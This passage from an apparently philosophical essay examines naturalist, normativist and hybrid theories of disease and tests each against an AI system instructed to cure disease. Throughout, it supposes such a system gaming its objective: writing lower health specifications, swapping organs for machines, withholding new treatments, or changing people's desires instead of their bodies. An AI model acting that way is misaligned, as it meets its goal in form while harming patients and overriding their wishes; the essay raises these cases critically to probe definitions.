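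The other difficulty is that engineered cells don't inherit anything directly from earlier cells. Seedless watermelons don't inherit directly from earlier ones either, because they are infertile. Growers recreate them each time by crossing two lines of plants that do have seeds. They keep doing this because people liked the previous seedless watermelons, so the trait is passed on partly through human knowledge. Kingma thinks an engineered cell could have indirect ancestors of the same kind. Even if a team succeeded at its first attempt, it would have followed published instructions for an earlier cell, which came from trial and error.

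She concludes that theories of selected function should either stop requiring selection to be "natural" or understand the word broadly enough to include human choices. Biological and engineered functions would then lie on a continuum. Philosophers could still reserve the word "disease" for dysfunction in living things, so a broken car wouldn't count as diseased.

Kingma's conclusion is a problem for the idea that disease is dysfunction. The OncoMouse is a laboratory mouse engineered to develop tumours. Laboratories keep breeding these mice because they get cancer, so the tumours help the lineage succeed, and a mouse without them would be the dysfunctional one. Kingma considers whether this should lead philosophers towards normativism, since the tumours are plainly bad for the mouse. She tentatively prefers to keep naturalism and compare the OncoMouse with mice in general, or with mice in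 a more natural environment. This correctly counts the tumours as disease, but someone again has to choose the comparison group.

### A synthetic heart

Suppose an AI system replaces a patient's failing heart with one of a new design, grown from living tissue. The new heart might develop a fault that halves the amount of blood it pumps. Or the system might have designed it to pump half as much as a natural heart, perhaps because a gentler pump lasts longer. Either way, the patient has to stop for breath on the stairs. Neither Hundertmark nor Kingma discusses this example, but their theories suggest three ways to judge it.

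| Source of the heart's function | Heart that develops a fault | Heart built to be weak |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it has no history | No dysfunction | No dysfunction |
| The designer's intention | Dysfunction | No dysfunction |
| The natural heart it replaced | Dysfunction | Dysfunction |

If the synthetic heart has no function, it can't malfunction, whatever it does to the patient. The Blueprint View would then absurdly count a breathless patient as completely healthy, because its imagined repair applies only to parts that can work well or badly and would leave both the heart and the breathlessness unchanged. If the heart stopped, disease would begin only when lack of oxygen damaged the patient's original organs. If an AI system had replaced those organs too, disease would be impossible, even though people would still collapse and die.

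Kingma's argument is a good reason to reject this reading. An AI system designing a heart would probably start from existing hearts and pumps, then test many versions and discard most of them. That process is a history of selection, even if it is short.

Philosophers of technology traditionally held that the designer's intention determines an artefact's function. The wings of an early aeroplane were for flying, even if the aeroplane never left the ground. This view correctly implies that the faulty synthetic heart is dysfunctional, but it also implies that a heart designed to be weak is working as intended. The system that designs the body also sets the standard for its health, so it could reach its goal by writing a lower specification. If it designed hearts to stop at the age of 60, a heart that stopped on time would be functioning properly. Under Boorse's theory, the system would have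 to alter a population to change the standard.

People could prevent this by having the patient or a regulator write the specification. Whether a heart counted as healthy would then depend on what somebody wanted from it, which is close to normativism.

The problem remains even if we consider which designs the system kept as well as what it intended. On Kingma's account, a trait's function is whatever led people to keep recreating it, as with the tumours of the OncoMouse. Suppose the AI system kept the heart designs that scored best on its own measure of disease. Scoring well would then explain why later hearts existed and be part of what they were for, even if the measure missed the breathlessness. Hundertmark lists intentional selection among the sources of function that philosophers have proposed, but leaves open which of them set the standard for health. The Blueprint View therefore doesn't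 yet settle what a healthy rebuilt body would be.

The third reading gives the most sensible results. The synthetic heart exists because natural hearts pump blood and its designer knew this, so natural hearts are its indirect ancestors, much as earlier seedless watermelons are the ancestors of later ones. It inherits the function of pumping enough blood for an active human life, and the system can't lower that standard by intending something else.

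But a part can inherit a function only if it replaces an earlier part. A new organ that removed a pollutant from the blood would have no predecessor to inherit a function from. The system might also rearrange the body so much that nobody could say which new part had replaced which old one. Even ordinary replacements can be hard to judge, because natural hearts also release a hormone that helps control blood pressure. A synthetic heart that didn't release it might count as defective, or the function might have passed to a pill that did the same thing.

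### Bodies that depend on devices

If only living things can have diseases, then a metal heart that fails is broken but not diseased. An AI system told to end disease could exploit this by replacing living organs with machines, whose failures would not count as disease.

*Rethinking health and disease in the age of the cyborg* (Monajemi, 2026) argues that medicine already faces a milder version of this problem. A pacemaker monitors the heart and corrects its rhythm, sometimes for years. Doctors could judge the unaided heart, which is still impaired, or the heart and pacemaker together, which may work well. Insulin pumps raise the same question, as does blood pressure that stays normal only with medication.

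If an AI system judged only the unaided organ, it would never finish treating these patients, because a pacemaker doesn't repair the heart. If it judged the organ and device together, it could count the patients as cured, but it would then have to treat a flat battery or a software error as a health problem, even when the patient's tissues hadn't changed. Monajemi accepts this consequence and holds that health belongs to the whole system of person and technology. He also points out that as devices become common, the statistics used to define normal function increasingly describe people who depend on them.

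This seems a better way to count failures than ignoring all nonliving parts. But it makes dependence easy to overlook, since a person who relied on a dozen machines could count as healthy as long as the machines worked. Monajemi recognises this danger and argues that health also requires resilience, including some protection against device failure and loss of technical support. He doesn't offer a complete theory, and he leaves open how much dependence is too much.

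### Letting physiology decide

Another way to assess new organs is by whether they help keep the body going, whatever their history. In *Disease, Dysfunction, and Synthetic Biology* (2014), the philosopher Sune Holm defends an organisational theory, on which a part's function depends on how it helps maintain the organism. This theory covers both evolved and engineered organisms, and it doesn't count the OncoMouse's tumours as healthy just because the mouse was engineered to develop them. One objection is that a candle flame also maintains itself, but nobody thinks it has organs or health.

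Lemoine (2025), in *Philosophy of Physiology*, thinks philosophers should examine the science before looking for a definition of disease. He uses "foundationalism" for the assumption that researchers need a fixed concept of disease before they can study diseases. In practice, he says, researchers decide disputed cases by looking for processes they already know from accepted diseases. For schizophrenia, they have looked for disturbed regulation of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and for infection before birth. Infection first counted as pathological because it explained harmful or abnormal conditions. Now that researchers understand it well, finding an infection is enough to show that a condition is a disease, even if it is common or harmless.

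New knowledge can also change which bodies count as diseased. Doctors traditionally defined atherosclerosis as a thickening of the artery wall caused by fatty deposits. Since the 1980s researchers have paid more attention to how the artery's lining regulates itself, and under some newer hypotheses not every thickening is pathological. An AI system that followed Lemoine's approach would have to revise which people it counted as diseased as physiology advanced.

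The approach is hardest to apply to a thoroughly rebuilt body, because known disease processes might not occur in it. Lemoine imagines mutant organisms in which every disease we know of is impossible. Some would still function worse than others, so defining disease as the low end of a range would mean that some of them were diseased. He thinks this makes the existence of disease trivially true and that theorists should look for its causes instead. An AI system that took this approach would not have to keep treating the bottom few per cent for ever. But if a synthetic heart failed in a way no pathologist had seen, researchers would have no known process to compare it with. They would have to begin, as they did with infection, by noticing that it harmed people.

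Lemoine's account may be more useful here. He describes health in terms of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps conditions such as body temperature within limits. Stable regulation isn't enough, because a body may also hold high blood pressure steady. A healthy balance is supposedly one that the whole organism could sustain indefinitely. Lemoine says that people have roughly similar healthy blood pressures because their organs constrain one another, and that doctors use averages only as a guide to what a body can sustain. In principle, a scientist who understood one body well enough could work out its healthy state without comparing it with other people's bodies or investigating its ancestors.

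A designer could apply that standard to a body that had never existed. However, Lemoine measures degrees of health by how long and how robustly an organism maintains its balance, and he offers this as an explanation of health, not as a goal for medicine. An AI system that adopted this measure as a goal might prefer the weak synthetic heart. If that heart kept a body stable for 200 years, the system would have a reason to install it even in people who would rather be able to run.

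## Disease as a harmful or unwanted condition: the normativist theories

Someone who refused the weak synthetic heart would probably say that they want to run, not that the heart departs from a biological standard. Normativists base the concept of disease on such value judgements, which physiology alone can't supply.

Boorse's theory counts a lifelong vegetarian's beef allergy as a disease, even though it will never harm her. Maung (2018), in *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?*, uses this example to point out that many accepted diseases harm only people with certain desires. Boorse would agree that nobody needs to treat her, but an AI system using his theory would identify the allergy as a disease and need a separate set of values to determine that it should not treat it. Normativists think those values belong in the concept of disease itself.

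Conley and Glackin (2021), in *How to Be a Naturalist and a Social Constructivist about Diseases*, give a more detailed argument based on the difference between sciences that mainly describe the world and sciences that mainly try to change it. An evolutionary biologist has good reason to compare organisms with the form that natural selection favoured, because most organisms cluster near it. An engineer compares a machine with what it is supposed to do, even if every existing machine falls short. Conley and Glackin think medicine is more like engineering, so its standard of health should be a target, which people choose by what they value. They admit that this argument is far from decisive, because a biological norm could also serve as a target, though they think it would be less suitable. The argument seems stronger for an AI system told to cure disease, because that is an instruction to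 change the world.

Cooper (2002) argues in *Disease* that a disease need not involve a dysfunction. Some researchers have suggested that anxiety disorders helped people survive when life was more dangerous, and that sociopathy helps some disadvantaged men have more children. These hypotheses are controversial, but Cooper thinks her argument needs only that they could have been true. Even if agoraphobia turned out to work exactly as natural selection shaped it, it would still ruin lives, and people would still want it treated. In her view, diseases form a class only because people care about pain, disfigurement and disability. Weeds are a similar class, since gardeners decide which plants belong to it, even though botanists can study each plant.

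It is unclear how many philosophers accept normativist theories. In *Health, consciousness, and the evolution of subjects*, Veit (2022) reports a consensus that health is primarily a normative concept. Conley and Glackin, who are normativists, say that purely normativist theories aren't widely held. Both could be right, because many philosophers who think the concept of health involves values also include a biological component in it.

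Animals are an awkward case for normativists because dinosaurs had cancer long before there were people to disapprove of it. Conley and Glackin suggest extending the moral community to include animals, so that their interests count too. This works fairly well if disease is defined as what is bad for the sufferer, since a tumour was presumably bad for the dinosaur, but less well if it is defined as what a society dislikes.

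### Conditions a society won't tolerate

Boorse's opponent Engelhardt thought doctors call conditions diseases for many different reasons. Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded in social justice alone*, classes him as both a normativist and a social constructivist, someone who ties disease to the norms of a particular society. An AI system following Engelhardt would have to learn which conditions its society considers medical problems and treat those. It could stop when nobody had such a condition, but it would have more to treat whenever the society began to consider another condition a medical problem.

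Conley and Glackin are more specific. They think people judge a condition to be a disease when they regard it as:

1. intolerable;
2. not a moral failing;
3. not worth reorganising society to remove all the disadvantage it causes;
4. worth spending resources to correct or relieve.

The second criterion distinguishes disease from moral failing. The official description of narcissistic personality disorder reads like a list of vices, but the diagnosis exempts the behaviour from moral blame. Some surprising conditions also seem to meet all four criteria, including adult illiteracy, which Conley and Glackin are willing to accept as a disease. An AI system using their criteria might therefore teach people to read as part of its medical work. It would finish when no condition met all four criteria, though cheaper treatments would make more conditions worth correcting.

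If a disease were whatever a society judged to be one, the system could also eliminate a disease by changing public opinion. A campaign that persuaded everyone to blame alcoholics for their drinking would abolish alcoholism as a disease without anyone drinking less. Conley and Glackin avoid this result by holding that to call something a disease is to make the four value judgements, but that the claim is true only if those judgements are correct. A successful campaign would therefore change only whether people called alcoholism a disease. The system would still need a way to find out which value judgements are correct, and an opinion poll can't guarantee the right answer.

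### Nordenfelt's vital goals

In *On the Concepts of Vital Goal and Happiness*, the Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt (2000) calls what a healthy person should be able to do "the most crucial problem in the philosophy of health". He answers that a person is completely healthy if and only if they can, in standard circumstances, reach all their vital goals, meaning the goals that are necessary, and together sufficient, for their minimal happiness in the long run. In his view, a disease is a state or process in at least one organ that tends to reduce the person's health, whether or not the organ is abnormal.

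In *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities*, Venkatapuram (2012) explains why Nordenfelt chose this standard. Nordenfelt rejected basic needs because some of them already presuppose an idea of health, and he rejected the satisfaction of desires because people can have harmful desires or want too little. Requiring happiness "in the long run" stops health from depending on momentary pleasure.

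In Nordenfelt's theory, people who don't yet know how to reach their goals can still be healthy. An African farmer who moves to a Nordic country may at first be unable to reach her goals there, but she is healthy as long as she can learn how. Nordenfelt calls the ability to acquire an ability a second-order ability.

On this theory, whether a bodily state is a disease can depend on what the person wants from life. Maung points out that blocked fallopian tubes would be a disease in a woman whose vital goals include having children, but not in one who is glad to be infertile. Boorse's theory counts them as a disease in both. An AI system couldn't settle the matter by adopting the common view, because there isn't one. In a survey of more than 8,000 people, only 38% agreed that infertility is a disease.

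A system using Nordenfelt's theory could stop once everyone was able to reach their vital goals. How long that took would depend on how ambitious people were. The philosopher Thomas Schramme imagined a high jumper called Lily, who is unhappy because she has trained for years without success. She has no disease in the ordinary sense, but Nordenfelt's theory seems to make her unhealthy, so the system would have a reason to rebuild her legs. Schramme also noted that, under the theory, Lily could become healthy by lowering her ambitions.

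Nordenfelt replies that health is a scale running from complete health to maximal illness. Lily is slightly below complete health, but she isn't ill unless her disappointment becomes debilitating. That would satisfy most doctors. But an AI system told to make everyone *completely* healthy would still have to do something about Lily, and one told only to cure illness would need a threshold for illness. Venkatapuram objects that Nordenfelt leaves this threshold unclear.

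### Repairing the knee or removing the wish

An AI system might change a person's ambitions for her, whereas Schramme's athlete changes her own. Suppose a woman has a weak knee ligament that holds on pavement but gives way on steep ground. It doesn't hurt, and it interferes only with climbing mountains, which she wants to do more than anything else. If she can't be even minimally happy in the long run without climbing, then climbing is one of her vital goals and the weak ligament is a disease.

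The system could rebuild the ligament or alter her brain so that she no longer cared about mountains. Either way, she could then reach all her vital goals. In the second case the ligament would be as weak as before, but it would no longer reduce her health, so it would no longer be a disease.

Because Nordenfelt ties vital goals to happiness, the system couldn't get rid of a survival goal by removing the wish for it. A person who stopped wanting food would still need it to stay alive, and so to be happy. In *Standard circumstances and vital goals*, he says that the goals necessary for survival are universal, while many others are individual. But the climber's happiness depends on mountains only because she cares about them, so the system could remove that goal by making her stop caring.

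The words "in the long run" rule out crude versions of the treatment. If the system deleted her passion without replacing it, she might be listless for the next thirty years, and the treatment would have failed by Nordenfelt's standard. A more capable system could give her a love of chess and check that it lasted, or leave her interests alone and make her easier to please. Venkatapuram raises a similar worry that a naturally cheerful person with a serious impairment could count as healthy. The long-term condition rules out temporary contentment, so it favours permanent changes to what people want.

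More recently, Nordenfelt has tied vital goals to a "minimally decent life", which depends less on a person's moods. But a life without mountaineering can be decent, so on this wording climbing probably isn't a vital goal, and the system would have no reason to repair the ligament either.

Philosophers already know a slower version of this problem. People who live in bad conditions for a long time often stop wanting what they can't have. A woman whose society has never let girls attend school may say she is content without an education. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences, and many refuse to measure well-being by satisfaction, because by that measure nobody would owe this woman anything more. Adapting can be good, as when someone gives up one ambition and finds another. But contentment produced by bad conditions is poor evidence that those conditions are acceptable. A system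 that removed the climber's wish would produce her contentment on purpose and then count it as a cure.

Venkatapuram proposes replacing individual goals with a fixed list of ten "capabilities" from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. These are things a person must be able to do or be to live with dignity, such as living to a normal age, forming emotional attachments, playing, and having some control over one's political surroundings. A healthy person can reach at least a threshold level of each. Lily is then healthy but disappointed, and so is the climber if she has other ways to play. Removing someone's wish for friends would not help the system meet its goal, because the list requires the ability to form attachments whether or not the person wants any.

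This closes the loophole for everything on the list, and the thresholds give the system a stopping point. But a universal list can't include individual goals, so it leaves out the climber's strongest ambition. It also makes the medical task enormous. If health includes control over one's political surroundings, a system told to make everyone healthy would have to reform governments.

A designer could instead keep Nordenfelt's theory and judge the system by the goals each patient had before treatment. The climber would then be cured only if she could climb. But Lily might ask a therapist to help her give up high jumping, and under this rule successful therapy would leave her no healthier. The designer could make an exception when patients ask for changes to their goals, but then the patients' permission, rather than the definition of health, would determine which changes are acceptable.

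### Bad luck that medicine can treat

Cooper looks for a way to separate diseases from other misfortunes without relying on dysfunction. In her theory, a condition is a disease if and only if:

1. it is a bad thing to have;
2. the person who has it is unlucky;
3. medicine could potentially treat it.

The first condition excludes harmless differences. Cooper leaves the question of what is bad for people to general moral theories. The second condition excludes unpleasant but normal experiences such as teething. Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, explains Cooper's idea of luck with the example of a 40-year-old woman whose heart valve doesn't close properly. She is unlucky because her valve works in many nearby possible worlds (roughly, the ways things could easily have gone). The third condition excludes misfortunes such as debt and lawsuits.

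The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Cooper can't say what makes a treatment medical. She can't define it as treatment for disease, because that would be circular. The philosopher John Harris's test has a similar problem. It defines a disorder as a harmful condition that emergency-room staff would be negligent not to remedy if they could. Taken literally, the test would require staff to teach immigrants the local language.

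For an AI system, the more serious problem is that the third condition depends on what the system can do. Heartbreak is bad to have, and many people who suffer from it are unlucky. If the system developed a drug that safely removed it, heartbreak would meet all three conditions. The same could happen with shyness and homesickness. Each new treatment would add to the list of diseases, so a system rewarded for keeping that list short would have a reason not to develop any. If "potentially" instead covers everything that some future medicine might treat, the list would stop growing, but it would include almost every misfortune with a basis in the body or brain from the beginning.

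The second condition can expand in the same way. Everybody needs sleep, so nobody is unlucky to need it. If the system freed most people from that need, anyone who still had it would be unlucky, because they could easily have been freed too. Removing the need for sleep would begin as a luxury and become the cure for a disease. The system could stop only when nobody had a bad condition that they might easily have escaped and that the system could treat.

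Cooper's theory handles the case of the system that edits weak kidneys into every embryo better than Boorse's four clauses do. Even if everyone had weak kidneys, they would be unlucky, at least at first, because they would have had strong ones if the system had left them alone.

### Complete well-being and social justice

Unlike Cooper's account, the World Health Organization's 1948 definition of health as complete well-being has no condition to separate medical problems from other problems. Venkatapuram notes that critics have often called it nonsensical, utopian and unfeasible. An AI system using this definition would treat anything that left a person less than completely well, including loneliness, debt and a boring job.

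Besides giving the system no point at which to stop, the definition ignores conflicts between one person's well-being and another's. If a man loves a woman who wants him to leave her alone, he isn't completely well without her, and she isn't completely well with him around. The system can't satisfy both of them as they are, so it has a medical reason to change what one of them wants. Across a whole population, changing desires might be the only way to make everyone completely well.

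*The metric and the threshold problem for theories of health justice* (2021) argues that public health needs a threshold to prevent "healthism", the expansion of the pursuit of health beyond treating and preventing disease. A health ministry's budget limits this expansion, but an AI system with plentiful resources would have only the threshold to stop it.

The philosopher Quill Kukla tries to connect health to social justice without requiring everyone to be perfectly well. Kukla (2022) observes that philosophers have struggled to say what kind of badness is essential to disease, partly because some diseases have no symptoms. In 2014, Kukla had proposed an "institutional" definition based on what medicine ought to deal with. Under this definition, a condition is a health condition if and only if, given a society's resources and situation, it would be best for collective well-being if health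 professionals played a substantial part in understanding or managing it.

An AI system using this definition would treat whatever was best left to medicine, and stop when leaving more to medicine would do no further good. But because the definition refers to *collective* well-being, the system might treat some people mainly for the benefit of others. For example, giving difficult employees a drug that made them more patient could count as treatment if their colleagues benefited enough.

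Veit argues that under the definition, any injustice could eventually count as a health condition, which would erase the difference between health and justice. If every condition that medicine could usefully address counted as a health condition, doctors would develop better tools for those conditions, and still more would qualify. This seems too quick, because Kukla asks what would be best, and even if doctors had a pill against hunger pangs, it would be better to give poor people food. Poverty would therefore not count as a health condition as long as other institutions handled it better. Veit's objection is stronger when one AI system can act as doctor, teacher and welfare office, because then no separate institution marks where medicine ends.

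Veit also objects that Kukla does not define justice. He imagines a strict religious majority that classifies a woman's refusal to bear her rapist's child as a mental disorder, on the grounds that treating it would serve collective well-being.

### The disease of running away

Doctors have made diagnoses like this. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania", a supposed disease that caused enslaved people to run away. He also claimed that enslaved people were prone to a second disease, which made them disregard their owners' property rights. In the 20th century, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia".

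Slaveholders' attitudes to running away could have met all four of Conley and Glackin's criteria. They found it intolerable, and Cartwright's diagnosis made it an illness instead of a crime. They would spend money to prevent it, but they wouldn't reorganise their society by abolishing slavery, which would have removed the problem. An AI system bound to their values would have tried to cure enslaved people of wanting to be free. If it had succeeded, its patients might have stopped complaining, and it would have recorded their contentment as evidence that the treatment worked.

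Nordenfelt's theory can better resist this because it starts from the enslaved person's own goals. But his definition also assumes "standard circumstances". If slavery was standard, an enslaved person couldn't reach the goal of freedom and so wasn't completely healthy. Under this definition, an AI system that took those circumstances as fixed could restore the person's health by removing the goal. Venkatapuram criticises the phrase "standard circumstances" because practices that cause the deaths of many women are also standard in some places. Nordenfelt allows "reasonable" circumstances to replace standard ones in some discussions, which would make the runaway healthy, but his theory doesn't explain which circumstances are reasonable.

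Normativists reply that false values can be criticised as values. Conley and Glackin hold that a claim about disease is right or wrong according to the value judgements behind it. On this view, Cartwright was wrong because it wasn't bad for enslaved people to want to escape. This seems to explain his mistake better than the naturalist's answer, which is that drapetomania wasn't a disease because running away involved no malfunction. If researchers had found a malfunction, perhaps an unusually weak fear response in people who escaped, curing them so that they stayed would still have been monstrous.

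The reply shows how people could have corrected Cartwright, but an AI system would have needed access to the better values. Those values were available in 1851, both in abolitionists' writings and in the actions of enslaved people who ran away. A system that learned its values from the medical journals and laws of the slave states would have missed them. Conley and Glackin say that in a democracy the main question about a disputed disease is whose attitudes should count. Enslaved people couldn't vote, and it was a terrible wrong that their society didn't count their attitudes.

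Thorell isn't a normativist and would give values a smaller role. She calls her position "subjectively salient naturalism". She thinks nothing in nature makes one definition of disease the correct one, so scientists choose a definition partly based on their interests. Once they have chosen, whether a particular heart is diseased doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Doctors use body mass index, for example, because they find it useful to divide weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres, but their interest doesn't change anyone's BMI. Scientists can't choose just any definition, though. The ratio of a person's IQ to the length of their nose is also a fact, but it wouldn't help explain or predict anything about their body.

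On Thorell's view, a society's dislike of a condition isn't enough to make it a disease, so slaveholders couldn't have created a disease by disapproving of escape. An AI system also couldn't cure the climber by changing what she wanted, because people would have chosen the definition of disease before the system began work, and her wishes wouldn't be part of it. That definition would determine what the system treated and when it stopped. If people chose Boorse's, the problem of the moving average would return. Thorell agrees with Boorse that calling a state a disease doesn't mean it is bad or that anyone should treat it, so someone would still need to tell the system to leave the vegetarian's beef allergy alone.

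## Disease as harmful dysfunction: the hybrid theories

A hybrid theory could leave the vegetarian's beef allergy alone without a separate instruction, because it counts a dysfunction as a disease only if it harms the person who has it. Jerome Wakefield, a professor at New York University, proposed the best-known version in 1992 as an account of mental disorder, and philosophers have since applied it to disease in general. He calls it the harmful dysfunction analysis. Taylor (2026), in *Is the Disease Concept Enough?*, sets out its two conditions:

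1. Some part of the body or mind fails to perform its selected-effect function.
2. The failure is harmful, "as judged by the standards of the person's culture".

The first condition excludes ordinary suffering and behaviour that a society merely disapproves of, such as running away from slavery. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, argues that the condition gives people a factual basis for objecting when psychiatrists diagnose normal distress as a disorder, without denying that mental disorders exist. Boorse accepts this condition, since he also thinks that requiring a dysfunction protects medicine from political abuse.

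The harm condition excludes trivial defects. Each person carries 100 to 200 new genetic mutations, most of them harmless, and Wakefield thinks a mutation in a gene with a function is usually a dysfunction. An AI system that had to correct every dysfunction might edit the genes of the whole population without making anyone feel better or live longer.

| | Harms the person | Doesn't harm the person |
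|---|---|---|
| Dysfunction | Liver failure after poisoning (a disease) | Cherry angioma, a small red dot on the skin (not a disease) |
| No dysfunction | Grief after a death (not a disease) | An uncommon blood type (not a disease) |

### A diseased part and a diseased person

Boorse and Wakefield disagree about whether a dysfunction is enough for disease. Wakefield accuses Boorse of assuming, without argument, that a person with a diseased part is diseased. Having red blood doesn't make a person red. Pathologists often find sperm with faulty tails in semen samples, yet they report that the man is healthy if there are too few faulty sperm to affect his fertility.

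Boorse replies that someone with a disease in their lung has a lung disease, and therefore has a disease and isn't completely healthy, just as a person with red blood is at least partly red. About one person in ten has a fungal infection of the foot at any time, and many never notice. Dermatology textbooks still call it athlete's foot, a disease that the person has, rather than the foot.

He also objects that the difference between parts and persons can't justify a harm condition. Wakefield allows that homosexuality might turn out to be a harmless dysfunction, but it could hardly be a dysfunction of one part, since attraction is between people. If it isn't a disease, the reason must be that it does no harm, whether the dysfunction is in a part or in the whole person. This objection seems right, so Wakefield's case depends on finding dysfunctions that doctors don't call diseases because they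 are harmless.

### Kidneys, carriers and mirror-image organs

Wakefield has offered ten such examples across several papers, including the kidney donor. He cites studies in which donors lived as long as similar people, had children as successfully and kept good overall kidney function. He says that losing a kidney is plainly a dysfunction, but that doctors are literally correct when they tell donors it won't damage their health.

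Boorse answers that kidneys have a large reserve. In chronic kidney disease, tests can stay normal until about half of the kidney's filtering units are gone, and doctors still call the condition a disease. Normal test results therefore can't show that a donor has no pathology. He adds that the disorder must belong to the donor, since the missing kidney "now resides happily in someone else".

In latent tuberculosis, the immune system contains the bacteria and the person has no symptoms. Wakefield argued in 2013 that most people infected with tuberculosis never develop the disease. Boorse points out that the typical sign of latent infection is a lung lesion, which is pathological by definition. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-10, also lists latent infection among infectious diseases. Some doctors reserve the word "tuberculosis" for the active stage, but that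 doesn't make the latent stage healthy.

The third example is situs inversus, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen are in mirror-image positions. The pathologist Matthew Baillie described a case in 1788 and called it a "monstrosity", but thought it couldn't have affected the man's health. Wakefield places the dysfunction in the embryo, where tiny moving hairs called cilia normally determine which side the organs grow on. Boorse replies that if mirror-image organs have never reduced anyone's chances of survival or reproduction, then putting the heart on the left was never a function under his theory or Wakefield's, and nothing has failed. Boorse's argument is stronger, because Wakefield admits that nobody knows why natural selection favoured the usual arrangement.

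The case of Mary Mallon, or "Typhoid Mary", matters more for an AI system. She was a New York cook who carried typhoid bacteria without symptoms and infected many people, several of whom died. Wakefield notes that newspapers called her healthy and that the ICD-10 lists carriers separately from people with typhoid fever. He concludes that a dysfunction is a disease only if it directly harms the person who has it, and that harm to others doesn't count. Boorse says that the doctors of the time denied only that she had typhoid fever, which leaves open whether she had some other disease. Her death certificate also listed the infection as a contributing cause.

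If Wakefield is right about Mallon, an AI system told only to cure disease would treat everyone she infected but have no direct reason to treat her. Her doctors tried hard to clear the infection and even considered removing her gall bladder. A designer using the harmful dysfunction analysis would need to add an instruction about preventing disease in others, and then decide what the system could do to a carrier who refused treatment, as Mallon's doctors had to.

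### Disease before anyone feels ill

Boorse also lists conditions that doctors call diseases although they do no harm. His examples include skin growths that appear with age, warts, and cherry angiomas. Wakefield had used the cherry angioma on his own abdomen as an example of a harmless dysfunction that nobody would seriously call a disorder. Boorse found cherry angiomas in the ICD-10 under diseases of the circulatory system, and in reference books on skin disorders. Wakefield has explained such listings as codes that doctors need when a condition has complications. That might account for some entries in the ICD-10, but not for those in reference books, which don't list diseases for billing purposes.

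Silent disease is a more serious problem for Wakefield. The first sign of diseased coronary arteries is often a fatal heart attack. As Boorse says, no doctor would claim that the victim was in perfect health until the moment of death. An AI system that waited for harm before acting would miss the years when treatment could have helped.

Wakefield and Conrad dealt with this in their 2020 paper, *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, by redefining harm in terms of a dysfunction's typical effects in standard circumstances, as judged by social values. An early tumour then counts as a disease even if doctors remove it before it hurts anyone. The philosopher Neil Feit, discussing their paper, worries that the change weakens the theory's main advantage, because many apparently harmless dysfunctions would count as diseases again. The vegetarian's beef allergy would probably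 be one of them, since beef allergies typically harm people who have them.

Boorse has better evidence about what medical books call disease. Wakefield's best remaining example may be mutations in genes such as BRCA1, which Boorse leaves for another paper. These mutations raise the risk of breast cancer, but the ICD's American version codes them as a susceptibility. Wakefield's account better captures what people usually want when they ask for health. A kidney donor who feels well, and will live as long as anyone else, has little reason to want a machine to grow her a new kidney just to make her normal.

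*A clarification on the Boorse–Wakefield debate about health* (2022) points out that Boorse's and Wakefield's theories compete only if they analyse the same concept, and that Boorse may be after a theoretical concept while Wakefield is after a clinical one. For an AI designer, the difference is smaller than the dispute suggests, because Boorse allows people to build narrower concepts, such as "harmful disease", on top of his own. Somebody would have to judge harm for a system told to cure harmful diseases in Boorse's sense, just as for one told to cure all diseases in Wakefield's. The two systems would have many of the same patients, though Boorse's and Wakefield's accounts of function would still differ in some cases.

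### The 1973 decision

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the next full revision of the association's diagnostic manual, supplied much of the reasoning. According to Wakefield, Spitzer never decided whether a dysfunction causes homosexuality. He argued that the answer didn't matter, because homosexuality did no significant harm. He reasoned that in an overpopulated world where heterosexual couples used birth control, people increasingly valued sexual love for mutual satisfaction and not for reproduction, and gay couples could have such love too.

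Wakefield thinks the harmful dysfunction analysis explains this reasoning and Boorse's theory can't. If a disease must be harmful, Spitzer could settle whether homosexuality is one without waiting for biologists to discover what causes sexual orientation. His argument was confused if dysfunction alone is enough, as Boorse holds.

Boorse is willing to say that it was confused. Medicine lists warts as a disease even when they do no harm, so proving that homosexuality is harmless wouldn't prove that it isn't a disease. If psychiatrists require harm and other doctors don't, he thinks this casts doubt on whether psychiatry is a branch of medicine. Psychiatrists have since loosened the requirement. Amoretti and Lalumera (2021), in *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?*, report that the 2013 edition of the manual says harm usually accompanies a mental disorder but no longer treats it as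 necessary. However, many diagnoses in that edition still require significant distress or impairment.

Wakefield concedes that Spitzer's argument also had a weakness. Spitzer counted suffering caused by social disapproval as harm when he discussed some other sexual conditions, but ignored it for homosexuality. Gay people in 1973 certainly suffered from other people's hostility. Whether that made homosexuality harmful depends on whether the harm is attributed to the condition or to the people who punished it, and the definition doesn't specify how to attribute it.

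An AI system told in 1970 to cure every disease would have tried to change gay people's sexual orientation if it had used Boorse's theory, or any theory that followed the prevailing opinion. If it had used Nordenfelt's theory, the result would have depended on each person's vital goals and on whether the system counted a hostile society as a standard circumstance.

A system using Wakefield's theory would first have had to determine whether homosexuality involved a dysfunction, which nobody knew. It would then have had to judge harm by the culture's standards. Spitzer's case relied on values that were still changing in 1973, and a system that surveyed psychiatrists three years earlier would have found that most considered homosexuality an illness. The harm condition would therefore probably not have protected gay people when they needed it. The dysfunction condition could have, but only if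 the designer had told the system to leave people alone until somebody proved a dysfunction.

In a BMJ blog post about the 1973 decision, Bingham asks whether allowing value judgements into the definition risks repeating the history of wrongful diagnosis. It does, but leaving them out is also risky. Under Wakefield's theory, homosexuality wouldn't be a disease even if researchers proved that it involved a dysfunction, as long as people continued to judge it harmless. A theory that required only dysfunction would classify it as a disease on that evidence.

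A person may also disagree with their society about whether they have been harmed in a medical sense. Ballesteros and Batalla discuss Jean Améry, a philosopher who survived the Holocaust and refused a diagnosis of concentration-camp syndrome. A system that judged harm only by social standards would have no reason to give his refusal special weight.

### Two ways to end a disease

A definition of disease that requires both dysfunction and harm gives an AI system fewer conditions to treat than one that requires only dysfunction or only harm. But under this definition, a condition stops being a disease when either is gone, so the system can cure it by repairing the dysfunction or by removing the harm and leaving the dysfunction in place.

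Suppose an infection destroys a woman's sense of smell. She misses the taste of food, and she once failed to notice a gas leak. The system could regrow the damaged nerve cells, which is what she would probably ask for. It could also remove the harm in at least three ways:

- It could change her, so that she no longer cared about food.
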